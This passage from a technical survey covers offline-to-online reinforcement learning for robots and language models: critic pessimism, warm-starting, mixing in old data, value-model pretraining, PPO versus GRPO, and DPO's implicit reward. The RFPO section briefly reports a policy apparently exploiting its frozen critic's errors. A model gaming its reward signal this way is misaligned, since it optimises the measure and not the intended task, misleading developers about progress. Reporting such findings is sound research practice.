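4. If a different action in s₁ is worth 0.55 and the critic rates it correctly, that action now has the highest estimate. The policy switches to it and loses 0.25 per attempt.
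5. Rewards at the end of the attempts would eventually raise the estimate at s₃, and the correction would pass back to s₂ and s₁. By then the policy has changed and may seldom reach s₃.

Old data interrupts this at the first step. Recorded steps from s₂ to familiar states have accurate targets near 0.8, which pull the estimate back up in every batch. Keeping the pessimistic penalty after discarding the old data makes the problem worse, because the penalty keeps lowering the estimates of actions the robot hasn't tried.

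Here the good action's own estimate falls, whereas in the earlier three-action example a mediocre action's estimate rose past a good one's. Cal-QL's floor can't rule this out, because it only stops the penalty from lowering an estimate, and in the spiral the bootstrapped target lowers it. The explanation fits IQL less well, because IQL's estimates fell too even though it has no penalty that deliberately lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Pessimism is therefore probably not the only cause.

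### Whether old data hurts later

Zhou and colleagues conclude that old data is useful at the start of the online stage and harmful later. Their first evidence is that, in three environments, RLPD starting from scratch overtook a pretrained Cal-QL that kept using old data. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of old data, since RLPD also uses it for half of every batch. The methods differ in other ways, including Cal-QL's penalty and its pretrained starting point. The result is better evidence against continuing a pessimistic algorithm on old data than against using old data at all.

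Their own method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), provides a closer comparison. It works as follows:

1. Load the policy and critic from offline training, usually with Cal-QL, and discard the recordings.
2. Let the policy act for 5,000 steps without changing it, and store the results.
3. Train both networks with soft actor-critic, which has no pessimistic penalty. WSRL uses ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step.

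The warm-up gives the critic accurate examples of the rewards the starting policy gets before any update can damage that policy. In the spiral example, the buffer would already hold many successful attempts that passed through s₃, so the estimate there could rise early. The warm-up steps serve the same purpose as old data but are closer to what the robot will encounter next. Using 5,000 of them worked better than using the same number of old recorded steps or keeping the whole dataset.

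On seven tasks, WSRL learned faster than other methods that discarded the offline data, and its final performance was usually higher. It also matched or beat methods that kept the data, including RLPD and versions of the older methods with the same number of critics and updates. Its performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly.

Removing WSRL's warm-up made results worse or much more variable in three environments. Continuing with Cal-QL instead of switching to soft actor-critic made learning much slower. Starting from the pretrained policy was crucial in the kitchen environment. The pretrained critic helped mainly in the ant mazes, where the offline data covers a wide range of situations. Elsewhere, a new critic sometimes did as well.

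#### The peg insertion test

The team also trained a real robot arm to insert a block with pegs into matching holes, using two wrist cameras. The offline dataset held about 17,000 steps saved from an earlier online training run, so it mixed good and bad behaviour. After offline training with Cal-QL, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After a further 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training with WSRL, it succeeded in all 20. With SERL, which had the same recordings in its replay buffer, the arm succeeded in none of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. It often stopped in unfamiliar positions or hovered without trying to insert the block.

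The test covered one task, with 20 attempts per policy. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%, although the improvement from 13 successes is too large to be likely by chance. The result is weak evidence of how often another training run would go as well. The test also can't show that discarding the data helped, since WSRL started with a trained policy and SERL with random weights. Comparing WSRL with a version that kept the recordings would have been more informative.

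### Protecting the policy or the dataset

In the three-regimes study, Li and colleagues found that WSRL clearly beat RLPD in a large ant maze but clearly lost to it when a simulated hand had to move a ball. To predict which approach will work, they propose comparing the average return of the pretrained policy, J(π₀), with that of the recordings, J(π_D), and protecting whichever has the higher return.

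The reasoning starts from the better of the two, J\* = max(J(π₀), J(π_D)). If worst and best are the lowest and highest scores during online training, then

$$\text{best} = J^* + (\text{worst} - J^*) + (\text{best} - \text{worst}).$$

Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time and the recorded attempts succeeded 40% of the time. If performance falls to 30% and then rises to 80%, the three terms are 60, −30 and +50. The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. It distinguishes losing too much of the starting performance from learning too little afterwards, either of which can lead to a poor result.

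Each approach had two versions. To protect the policy, the researchers used either a 5,000-step warm-up or the offline method's own penalty, applied only to new data. To protect the dataset, they filled half of each batch with old data and either started from the pretrained weights or reset them to random ones. The reset version is close to RLPD. They combined 21 datasets with three offline methods for a total of 63 settings and ran each setting ten times. In each setting, they compared the better version of each approach.

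| Result of online training | Policy clearly better than dataset | About equal | Dataset clearly better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy won | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Protecting the dataset won | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings and predicted the opposite of what happened in 3. In the other 15, either the prediction or the result was a tie. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always protecting the dataset in 25, so the rule did substantially better than either fixed choice.

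A policy is most often worse than its dataset when the dataset contains near-expert recordings of a task with rare rewards and offline training fails to reproduce them. Discarding such recordings made the critic's error on them more than ten times larger than in an example where the policy was better than its dataset. In 13 of the 23 settings where the dataset was better, resetting the weights to random values worked better than keeping them. Where the policy was better, the warm-up beat the penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty was preferable only when the policy was already nearly optimal.

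The measurement must use real returns. When Li and colleagues sorted the same settings by the critic's value estimates instead, the rule was right in only 51% of cases and gave the opposite answer in 30%.

Average return is a crude summary of a dataset, though. If 10% of the recordings succeed completely and the rest fail, the dataset has a lower average return than a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, even if those few successes show the only way to solve the hardest version of the task. Li and colleagues recognise that coverage matters too and leave it for later work. They also tested only simulated control tasks, and the task was the same offline and online.

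#### Reversals in the 2026 experiments

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues tested the pretrained weights, the conservative penalty and the old data on the same family of simulated tasks, switching each on or off while holding the other two fixed. Each helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The choices also interacted, so the effect of keeping the old data could depend on whether the penalty was active.

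These results make any single recipe hard to defend, but they don't provide a better rule for choosing one. Two of the researchers had also worked on the three-regimes study, so the two papers are not fully independent. Ma and colleagues recommend estimating before training how well the old policy and data fit the task, then checking during training whether they still help. The robot's ordinary online experience can show whether the critic's value estimates still fit its current environment, and whether the old data still overlaps with the situations the robot meets there.

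### Why language models might keep old data

The downward spiral can't happen under GRPO, which has no critic, so the reasons to keep fixed data are different. General text might preserve skills that reinforcement learning doesn't train. Solutions from a stronger model might help with problems that the model being trained never solves by itself, but the evidence for this is weaker.

#### General text during reinforcement learning

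Mixing in old text is not new. InstructGPT added a pretraining term to PPO's objective to reduce losses on public benchmarks. In simplified form, training maximised

$$\text{reward} - \text{KL penalty} + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{pretraining text}}[\log \pi(z)],$$

where c sets how much the old text counts. Methods of this kind need someone to choose c and sometimes to change it during training.

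In October 2026, Song and colleagues put both sources into one loss. For a batch of texts y, some fixed and some generated, it is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}),$$

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, not counting prompts. Fixed text has weight 1. A wrong answer has weight 0, and a correct one has weight 1 divided by the share of answers to the same prompt that were correct. If the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4. The influence of the old text then depends mainly on how much of it is in the batch. This doesn't always beat a separate coefficient. With the same data on harder puzzles, separately weighted losses often did better.

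In the main test, the team trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters on mathematics for 12,000 updates, with 512 generated answers in each. They varied the share of tokens that came from a general collection of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning examples. The scores below are percentages except in the last column, where a negative number means the model predicts held-out general text better than it did before reinforcement learning.

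| General text in the batches | Mathematics | Coding | Science questions | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 0 |
| None | 24.8 | 20.3 | 50.2 | +0.074 |
| 0.5% throughout | 24.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | −0.087 |
| 5% throughout | 23.9 | 15.9 | 65.1 | −0.147 |
| 2% at first, falling to zero by halfway | 24.8 | 18.9 | 64.3 | −0.063 |
| Same collection used before reinforcement learning instead | 24.2 | 20.6 | 53.0 | +0.047 |

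Adding a very small share of old text raised the science score by more than 10 points and barely affected mathematics. The science score ended far above its starting level, so part of the gain must be new learning rather than preserved memory. Training on mathematics alone had also improved coding by almost 4 points, but a constant 0.5% of old text cancelled that gain.

The collection contained plenty of code, so a lack of code did not cause the loss. Removing the main code sources raised the coding score from 16.5 to 18.7. Replaying data about a skill does not necessarily protect that skill, perhaps because continuing a file of code is different from answering a programming question.

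The schedule that stopped using old text halfway through kept most of the science gain and recovered more than half of the lost coding gain. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where old data was most useful early, but the mechanism must be different because this language model had no critic to stabilise.

Mixing also affected how well the model learned its next task. Song and colleagues trained the mathematics models on coding, without any old text. The model that had used 5% started with a lower coding score than the one trained in separate stages, but finished higher on both tests (25.0% against 22.9%, and 32.7% against 29.8%).

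In a separate experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, the abrupt change of data raised the loss on pretraining text the most. Training on logic puzzle solutions in their own stage raised it from 2.54 to at least 4.14, while mixing the same solutions into the last part of pretraining left it at 2.54. Continuing to add pretraining text during reinforcement learning reduced this loss in all eight configurations tested, but usually lowered puzzle accuracy.

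The models were small, and most runs trained on only one kind of task. The best share could be quite different for a large model that trains on many tasks at once. The experiments support testing a share of a few percent or less and measuring each skill separately, since an average across skills would have hidden the trade-off between science and coding.

#### A stronger model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds solutions from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1 to the model's own answers in each GRPO group. Suppose a group has seven of the model's own answers and one outside solution. If only the outside solution is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the model's answers gets about −0.4. Without it, the model would learn nothing from the problem. If six of the model's seven answers are also right, the outside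 solution's advantage falls to about +0.4, so it has less influence as the model improves.

Several methods vary this idea. ReLIFT alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, while SRFT applies both losses in the same batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest. HPT switches between SFT and GRPO depending on how often the model succeeds. Many of these methods appeared to beat ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

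Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that much of this advantage came from weak baselines. A bug in the widely used DeepSpeed software silently discarded most of the data in each SFT update, and a second bug weighted the examples wrongly. Fixing both raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0. SRFT's baseline was weak instead because its training settings were poorly chosen.

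With the SFT stage working properly, SFT followed by GRPO scored 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best mixed method. All the methods used the same collection of about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with, so the mixed methods started with almost no reward, whereas after SFT the model was earning about 60% of the possible reward when GRPO began. SRFT did better on science and general knowledge tests with the Qwen model, scoring 62.5 against 59.9 for the sequence.

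This is good evidence for learning from the stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning starts, but it doesn't settle whether to discard them afterwards. The mixed methods all started from the base model, so no run did SFT first and then kept the stronger model's solutions in the GRPO groups.

Two other papers suggest when keeping the offline data might be worthwhile. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that guidance helps when all of the model's own answers to a problem are wrong, and that using it more widely hurts learning. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) deals with facts that are new to a model. Often none of the model's own answers contain the fact, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and the method therefore keeps outside answers in the training mixture even after SFT.

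Another difficulty is that outside solutions may look very unlike the model's own writing. *RePO* (2026) addresses this by having the model rewrite an outside solution in its own style before training on it. Robotics has no close equivalent, because a robot generally can't turn a recorded movement into one it would have made itself.

### Applying the three-regimes rule to text

Applying the rule would require the success rates of both the starting model and whatever wrote the fixed answers, measured on the same problems with the same scoring.

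**Answers from a stronger teacher.** Suppose the model solves 50% of the problems after SFT and the teacher solves 80%. The dataset is better than the policy, so the rule favours keeping the teacher's answers in the batches. It might also favour undoing the offline training, since resetting the weights often helped robots in this situation. A language model would be reset to the base model, not to random weights, which is roughly where LUFFY and the other mixed methods start. But Limozin and colleagues found that SFT followed by GRPO without the teacher's answers did better than the mixed methods.

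**Answers from the model itself.** If an earlier version of the model wrote the answers and solved 40% of the problems, while the current version solves 50%, the rule favours protecting the current model and discarding the old answers. If the current version wrote the answers, the two success rates are about equal, so the choice should make little difference.

Filtering can reverse the second result. Developers often keep only the correct answers, which gives the dataset a success rate of 100%. Even a weak model's old answers then look better than the model itself, although they contain nothing it couldn't already write. The same problem affects the teacher's answers, and the 46,000 solutions in Limozin and colleagues' experiments had been filtered this way. Comparing success rates before filtering avoids this problem, but it still ignores which problems the model and the teacher can each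 solve. A teacher's answers could be worth keeping even if its average success rate is lower, as long as it solves problems that the model always gets wrong.

Li and colleagues did not test their rule on language models, and none of the language model experiments described here tested it either. Limozin and colleagues' comparison is the closest to a test, but it changes the starting model as well as the data. A proper test would start several GRPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint, some with the fixed answers and some without, and repeat this for answers from weaker and stronger writers.

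A developer also can't use the rule to decide whether to keep general text, because web pages have no success rate on a mathematics problem and serve to preserve other skills. Zhao and colleagues' survey of post-training similarly separates methods that make new behaviour reachable from those that preserve existing behaviour between stages. A developer who wants both would have to choose the teacher's solutions by their effect on the trained task and the general text by its effect on everything else.

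## Preparing a language model's value model before reinforcement learning

After deciding what to do with the offline data, a developer has to choose whether to keep the critic from the offline stage, train it further before the policy changes, or start with a new one. Developers who train language models with PPO face a similar choice when they initialize the value model, and poor starting weights can ruin a run within a few updates.

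### Replacing a robot's offline critic

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, train no critic offline at all. Their method, CFP, works like this:

1. Train the policy to imitate the recordings for a million updates.
2. Create a critic with random weights and train it on the same recordings, usually for 10,000 updates, which take about 30 seconds. During this warm-up, the policy also starts to shift towards actions the new critic rates highly.
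3. Let the robot act, add its experience to the recordings, and keep training both networks.

WSRL's warm-up has a similar purpose but uses new experience from the robot, which CFP's doesn't need.

Without a warm-up, training could become unstable. The length of the warm-up mattered little as long as the critic could influence the policy. When the policy only imitated the recordings during the warm-up, longer warm-ups generally led to worse results later, and the critic's average estimate fell. The team's explanation is that most of the recordings are poor, so a critic that evaluates an imitation of them learns low values. This makes the critic pessimistic even without a CQL penalty.

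The team tested CFP with four algorithms on 25 OGBench tasks and on three tasks from Robomimic, another set of robot-arm problems, with recordings of successful human demonstrations. The results for one algorithm, QC, are the most informative. QC's policy imitates the recordings in both versions, and the critic only picks the best of several candidate movements, so the two versions differ only in the critic they start with. Average final success rates were:

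| Tasks | Offline critic kept | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a grid of lights | 40% | 66% |
| Moving three cubes | 62% | 70% |
| Moving four cubes | 73% | 72% |
| Three tasks with human demonstrations | 97% | 97% |

With the other three algorithms, the conventional version also uses its critic to improve the policy offline, while CFP trains the policy only by imitation. CFP therefore often starts the online stage with a much lower success rate. On one OGBench task, it began at 5% instead of 99%, although both versions reached 100%. This matters little in simulation, but on a real robot it could mean many extra failures. On the hardest task with human demonstrations, CFP raised one algorithm's final success rate from 73% to 82% and lowered another's from 23% to 12%. The team suspects that discarding the critic helps when its estimates fit the online environment badly, but cannot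 yet predict when that will happen.

An inherited critic can also be useful. WSRL benefited from one in the ant mazes, where the recordings cover a wide range of situations. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) compared critics from different sources and found that a randomly initialized one guided the policy poorly. Critics from earlier online runs were the best starting points, leading to faster improvement and higher final scores than the offline critic, even when the policy from the earlier run had scored only 12 out of 100.

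Pretraining a critic can be useful, depending on whether the critic has learned from experience like what the policy is about to have. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* keeps the offline critic, trains a second one on the old data and a little new data, and gradually changes how much weight each has in the policy's updates.

### Why answers shrink under PPO

SFT and DPO don't train a value model, so PPO's value model often starts as a copy of a reward model. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that this fails for models that reason at length. Soon after training began, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

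The cause is that reward models and value models have to predict different things. A reward model learns to score finished answers. It tends to give unfinished ones low scores, and the earlier the text breaks off, the lower the score. A value model should instead predict the final reward from every position, so half a page of sound reasoning should get a high value even though it contains no answer yet.

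Generalized advantage estimation turns these low scores into misleading advantages. With no discounting, the advantage of token t in an answer of T tokens is

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where counting starts at t = 0 and V is zero after the last token. Each δ measures how much the prospects seem to improve with one token.

Suppose the model writes four-token answers that are right half the time, whichever tokens it picks. Every value should be 0.5, and the average advantage of every token should be zero. The copied reward model instead gives values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the four tokens. With λ = 0.95, the averages over many answers are:

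| Token | Value before it | Average δ | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first token's advantage is 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about 0.37. The token did not improve the response. Its advantage is the largest only because more of the false improvements come after it.

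In a long answer, the real reward does little to correct the error. It enters the sum at the last token, and its weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token further back. About 60% remains after 10 tokens and, as Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO*, only about 0.6% after 100. This would be harmless with an accurate value model, because its estimates for later positions would already reflect the likely reward. But when the value model is a copy of the reward model, the advantages of early tokens come almost entirely from wrong estimates. If the value model trains with the same λ, its targets for early positions also consist mostly of its own later estimates, so the errors are slow to disappear.

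Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. That explanation is missing a step, because a bonus shared by every possible token at a position doesn't favour any of them. But the token that ends the answer receives the real reward immediately, while any other token leads to more unfinished text, which the value model undervalues.

Suppose a model is partway through a problem. It has a 30% chance of being right if it answers now and a 50% chance if it reasons for another thousand tokens. The value model assigns 0.1 to the current text and about 0.12 to the text over the next few dozen tokens. Ending the answer therefore has an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, while continuing has an advantage of only about +0.02, because the eventual reward is too far away to affect the estimate. Training then favours answering now, even though continuing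 is more likely to produce a correct answer. The formula implies this effect, but Yuan and colleagues did not isolate it in an experiment.

#### The resemblance to the robot case

In the three-action example, a mediocre action with an accurate estimate displaced a good action whose estimate was too low. Similarly, if the value model underestimates the value of continuing to reason, ending an answer early looks good by comparison.

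The errors have different causes. CQL is designed to underrate actions that are rare in the recordings, whereas the copied reward model underrates text because of its position in the answer, even if the language model writes that text all the time. More varied SFT data wouldn't help, since the reward model would still have been trained only on finished answers. Language model developers have an easier remedy than robot developers, because the SFT model can safely generate as many answers as are needed to train the value model.

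### Value pretraining and its results

Yuan and colleagues call their remedy value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. "Calibrated" here means that the estimates match the returns the model really gets, not that they stay above a floor as in Cal-QL. The method makes two changes:

1. **Value pretraining.** The SFT model generates answers without changing, and the value model learns to predict the final reward from every position. It uses Monte Carlo returns (λ = 1), so its targets contain none of its own guesses. Reinforcement learning starts from the saved value model.
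2. **Decoupled λ.** Once the policy starts to change, the value model keeps λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use 0.95. The value model can cope with noisy targets, whereas noisy advantages slow the policy's learning.

They tested it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first seen a few dozen examples of the reasoning format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was:

| Method | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 16,000 tokens |
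|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| VC-PPO without decoupled λ | 29.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

The headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, therefore comes partly from a better method and partly from allowing longer answers. With the same length limit, the score still rises from 5.6 to 41.9, which is a large gain. These were strong scores for a model of this size in March 2025. By late 2026, a 35-billion-parameter model scored above 90 on the same problems, so the comparison between methods is now more useful than the scores.

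More value pretraining did not always help. At the same point in reinforcement learning, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the 150-step version overfitted, though differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. The value model's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret this as the model first learning the right range of values and only later learning which tokens help. If so, pretraining that stops right after the fast drop would end before the model learns which tokens help.

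The policy's λ also affected the score, which was 29.4 at λ = 1, 41.9 at 0.99, 41.3 at 0.95 and 34.3 at 0.9. Some reliance on the value model helped once its estimates were good.

#### VAPO

A fixed λ of 0.95 treats a 100-token answer and a 10,000-token answer alike. VAPO, from the same company a month later, makes the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

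This gives a λ of 0.8 for a 100-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. In the longer answer, the reward keeps over a third of its weight 500 tokens before the end. With λ fixed at 0.95, its weight falls to that level 20 tokens before the end.

VAPO also adds several techniques that have nothing to do with the value model, such as extra imitation of the model's own correct answers. Yue and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured the AIME 2024 score:

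| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without decoupled λ | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, a leading method without a critic | 50 |

Without value pretraining, VAPO collapsed much as ordinary PPO did, even with all its other improvements in place. This is strong evidence that the value model's starting point matters in its own right. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for using a value model, since some of VAPO's other techniques could also help a method without one.

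### Warm-up for agents

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from models that act as agents. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps. The policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialised and not warmed up. Returns in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, and a random critic can predict values far outside that range. Training only the critic for the first 30 steps prevented the collapse.

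Simply making the critic predict 0.1 for every state at the start also worked. It even led to faster learning, because the policy could start training at once. A constant estimate contains no information about which actions help, but it also creates no false improvements from one token to the next. The last token's advantage is −0.1 if the agent fails and +0.9 if it succeeds. The constant still has to be roughly right. On tasks where the agent already succeeds 80% of the time, 0.1 would be far too low, and stopping early could again look better than continuing. Beechey and colleagues recommend using a warm-up as well, in case the constant is wrong.

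*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) measured how warming up the critic, or value model, affects final accuracy. The paper's method, CARL, teaches a language model when to use a search engine or calculator. The critic estimates the chance of a correct answer before and after each tool call, and the change in that estimate becomes the call's advantage. The paper compared three ways of starting the critic: no warm-up, warm-up on randomly chosen attempts, and warm-up on a balanced set of questions that the model could and couldn't answer without tools, each attempted both with and without them.

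On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two facts from Wikipedia, the results were:

| Critic's start | CARL, 7B model | Ordinary PPO, 7B model | CARL, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 39.2 | 37.5 | 29.6 |
| Random attempts | 43.8 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Balanced attempts | 47.9 | 42.8 | 40.4 |

Without the warm-up, CARL scored almost 9 points lower at 7 billion parameters and almost 11 points lower at 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter results are more reliable because they average three runs. Changing details of the balanced set, such as its exact proportions, made little difference. Because CARL's critic shares most of its network with the policy, training a randomly initialized critic also damages weights that the policy uses, which then has to be corrected in further training.

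Developers can see a bad start in the critic's *explained variance*,

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where R is the return an attempt really earned. A perfect critic scores 1, a constant one scores 0, and a critic whose errors vary more than the returns themselves scores below 0. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent that works in a computer terminal, reports −33.6 at the start of a run without warm-up. The figure was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. With a warmed-up critic, it stayed above zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

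#### Which answers the critic should learn from

VC-PPO's value model learns only from the SFT model's answers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *S3AC* that a weak SFT model produces few answers that are both long and correct, so the value model values such answers poorly when they become common as the policy improves. They instead pretrained the value model on answers from several models of different strengths. Its early estimates were more accurate, and the policy learned faster.

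This agrees with the robot results, where critics also benefited from broad data. But answers from other models can also make a critic's estimates less accurate, because the value of a partial answer depends on which model will continue it. A strong model may complete a half-finished proof that a weak one would not. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which trains a critic to reason in words before giving a number, found that even GPT-5 predicted another model's success poorly without enough knowledge of that model. It therefore trains its critic on the actual results of the policy the critic evaluates, both before and during reinforcement learning.

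Shen and colleagues also found a problem with how gradients are scaled. A value model is usually a pretrained network with a new output layer, and early in training the new layer's gradients are much larger than those of the rest of the network. Most training code scales all gradients down together when their combined size exceeds a limit. If the new layer's gradient has size 50, the rest of the network's has size 0.5, and the limit is 1, scaling shrinks the latter to about 0.01. Starting the output layer with very small weights and raising the limit to 10 reduced the problem.

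### Using a pretrained critic as the reward

A critic that predicts success well could replace the check on the model's answer, as well as help compute advantages. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues proposed using a frozen critic for both, a method they called reward-free policy optimization (RFPO). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary PPO, froze its critic after 800 steps, and continued training the policy without reference answers.

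The critic's raw value was a poor reward because, among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave lower values to longer ones. A policy trained on this reward shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of length from 512 checked answers and subtracted it from the value. They then gave a reward of 1 to answers whose adjusted value was above a threshold and 0 to the rest. With this reward, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value.

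After 300 further steps, the model trained with RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests, up from 40.0%. Ordinary PPO with checked answers started from the same score and reached 41.8%. PPO gained so little that coming close to it is weak evidence for RFPO. The gap was wider on the training problems, where PPO raised the share of correct answers from 52% to 56%, while RFPO reached only 53% to 54%. By then, the critic's acceptance rate was about 5 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the critic's mistakes.

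RFPO still needs checked answers, since its critic had already learned from about 560,000 of them. The method is more attractive when checking is slow or many attempts don't finish, because the critic can score an incomplete answer. Each training step also took 28% less time because the critic no longer needed updating.

Li, Li and colleagues argue that repeated policy updates on the same batch, not the value model, make PPO unstable on long answers. Of their runs with several updates per batch, 23 of 29 failed, compared with 8 of 45 with a single update. The runs also differed in starting model, reward and batch size, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Their final recipe uses λ = 1 throughout and trains the value model alone for the first 30 steps, which already addresses both problems Yuan and colleagues found. A developer can combine small policy updates with a prepared value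 model.

### What GRPO avoids and gives up

GRPO needs neither a second network nor this preparation. It computes advantages only from real rewards, so a wrong value estimate can't make early tokens or short answers look good. However, it can't compute those advantages until the slowest answer in each group is finished, and it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

CARL's experiments show how much the last limitation can matter for agents. On three search benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.4 when each step's advantage came from the change in the critic's estimate. The average fell to 26.0, about the same as GRPO's 25.8, when training kept the critic but judged every step by the final result. This version could not credit a useful search while blaming the misreading of the page that followed.

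For mathematics, a critic may be less useful early in an answer, possibly because the opening of a solution does little to determine whether it succeeds. From the first 256 tokens, the RFPO critic distinguished hard problems from easy ones but could barely predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 84% of the time.

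In November 2026, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. They argue that the better choice depends on the batch size B, the number of attempts behind each policy update. They describe how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match, by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

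The constant c is the match that would remain with unlimited data, and ν measures noise. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the match is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods match equally well at 1,500 attempts.

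The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO led at small batch sizes. At 1,024 attempts per batch, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model and matched the versions that relied on theirs less. For an agent working in a terminal over up to 64 turns, PPO still led at 512 attempts, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048, though this comparison used one training run per setting. The value models were well prepared and received information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers in mathematics, so a developer with a poorly prepared value model should expect less from PPO.

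Wei and colleagues also found that the critic was worth the extra computation when the budget allowed only small batches. With larger batches, GRPO reached similar accuracy with less computation. Long agent tasks favour a critic because each attempt takes a lot of computation, which limits batch size, and because the outcome depends on many separate decisions.

Critics remain the less common choice in 2026. Most open developers dropped them after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO in early 2025, and Shen and colleagues list recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi among those trained without one. Interest in critics has since returned, mainly for training agents and for training with a single attempt per prompt, where GRPO has no other attempts to compare against. S3AC extends the evidence to a model with 397 billion parameters. That model averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks when trained with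 a critic and 85.1 when trained with a modern form of GRPO. With one attempt per prompt, S3AC's 35-billion-parameter model kept improving when trained with a critic, while under the two methods without one, performance improved at first and then declined.

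## Pessimism and reward scale in offline preference tuning

A poorly initialized value model can ruin a PPO run, and CQL's low value estimates can make a robot abandon a good action. DPO trains no value model, but the model's probabilities imply a reward for every answer, and the scale of that reward can drift during training. When it drifts downwards, the model becomes less likely to write the answers people preferred.

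### The DPO loss and its implicit reward

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the reward r(x, y) were known, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

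As in reward modelling, the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

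Each of the two terms is an *implicit reward*, β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log ratios. If β is 0.1 and the log ratios are +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the loss is −log σ(0.2), or 0.598. Log ratios of −9 and −11 give the same loss, although the preferred answer is then about 8,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

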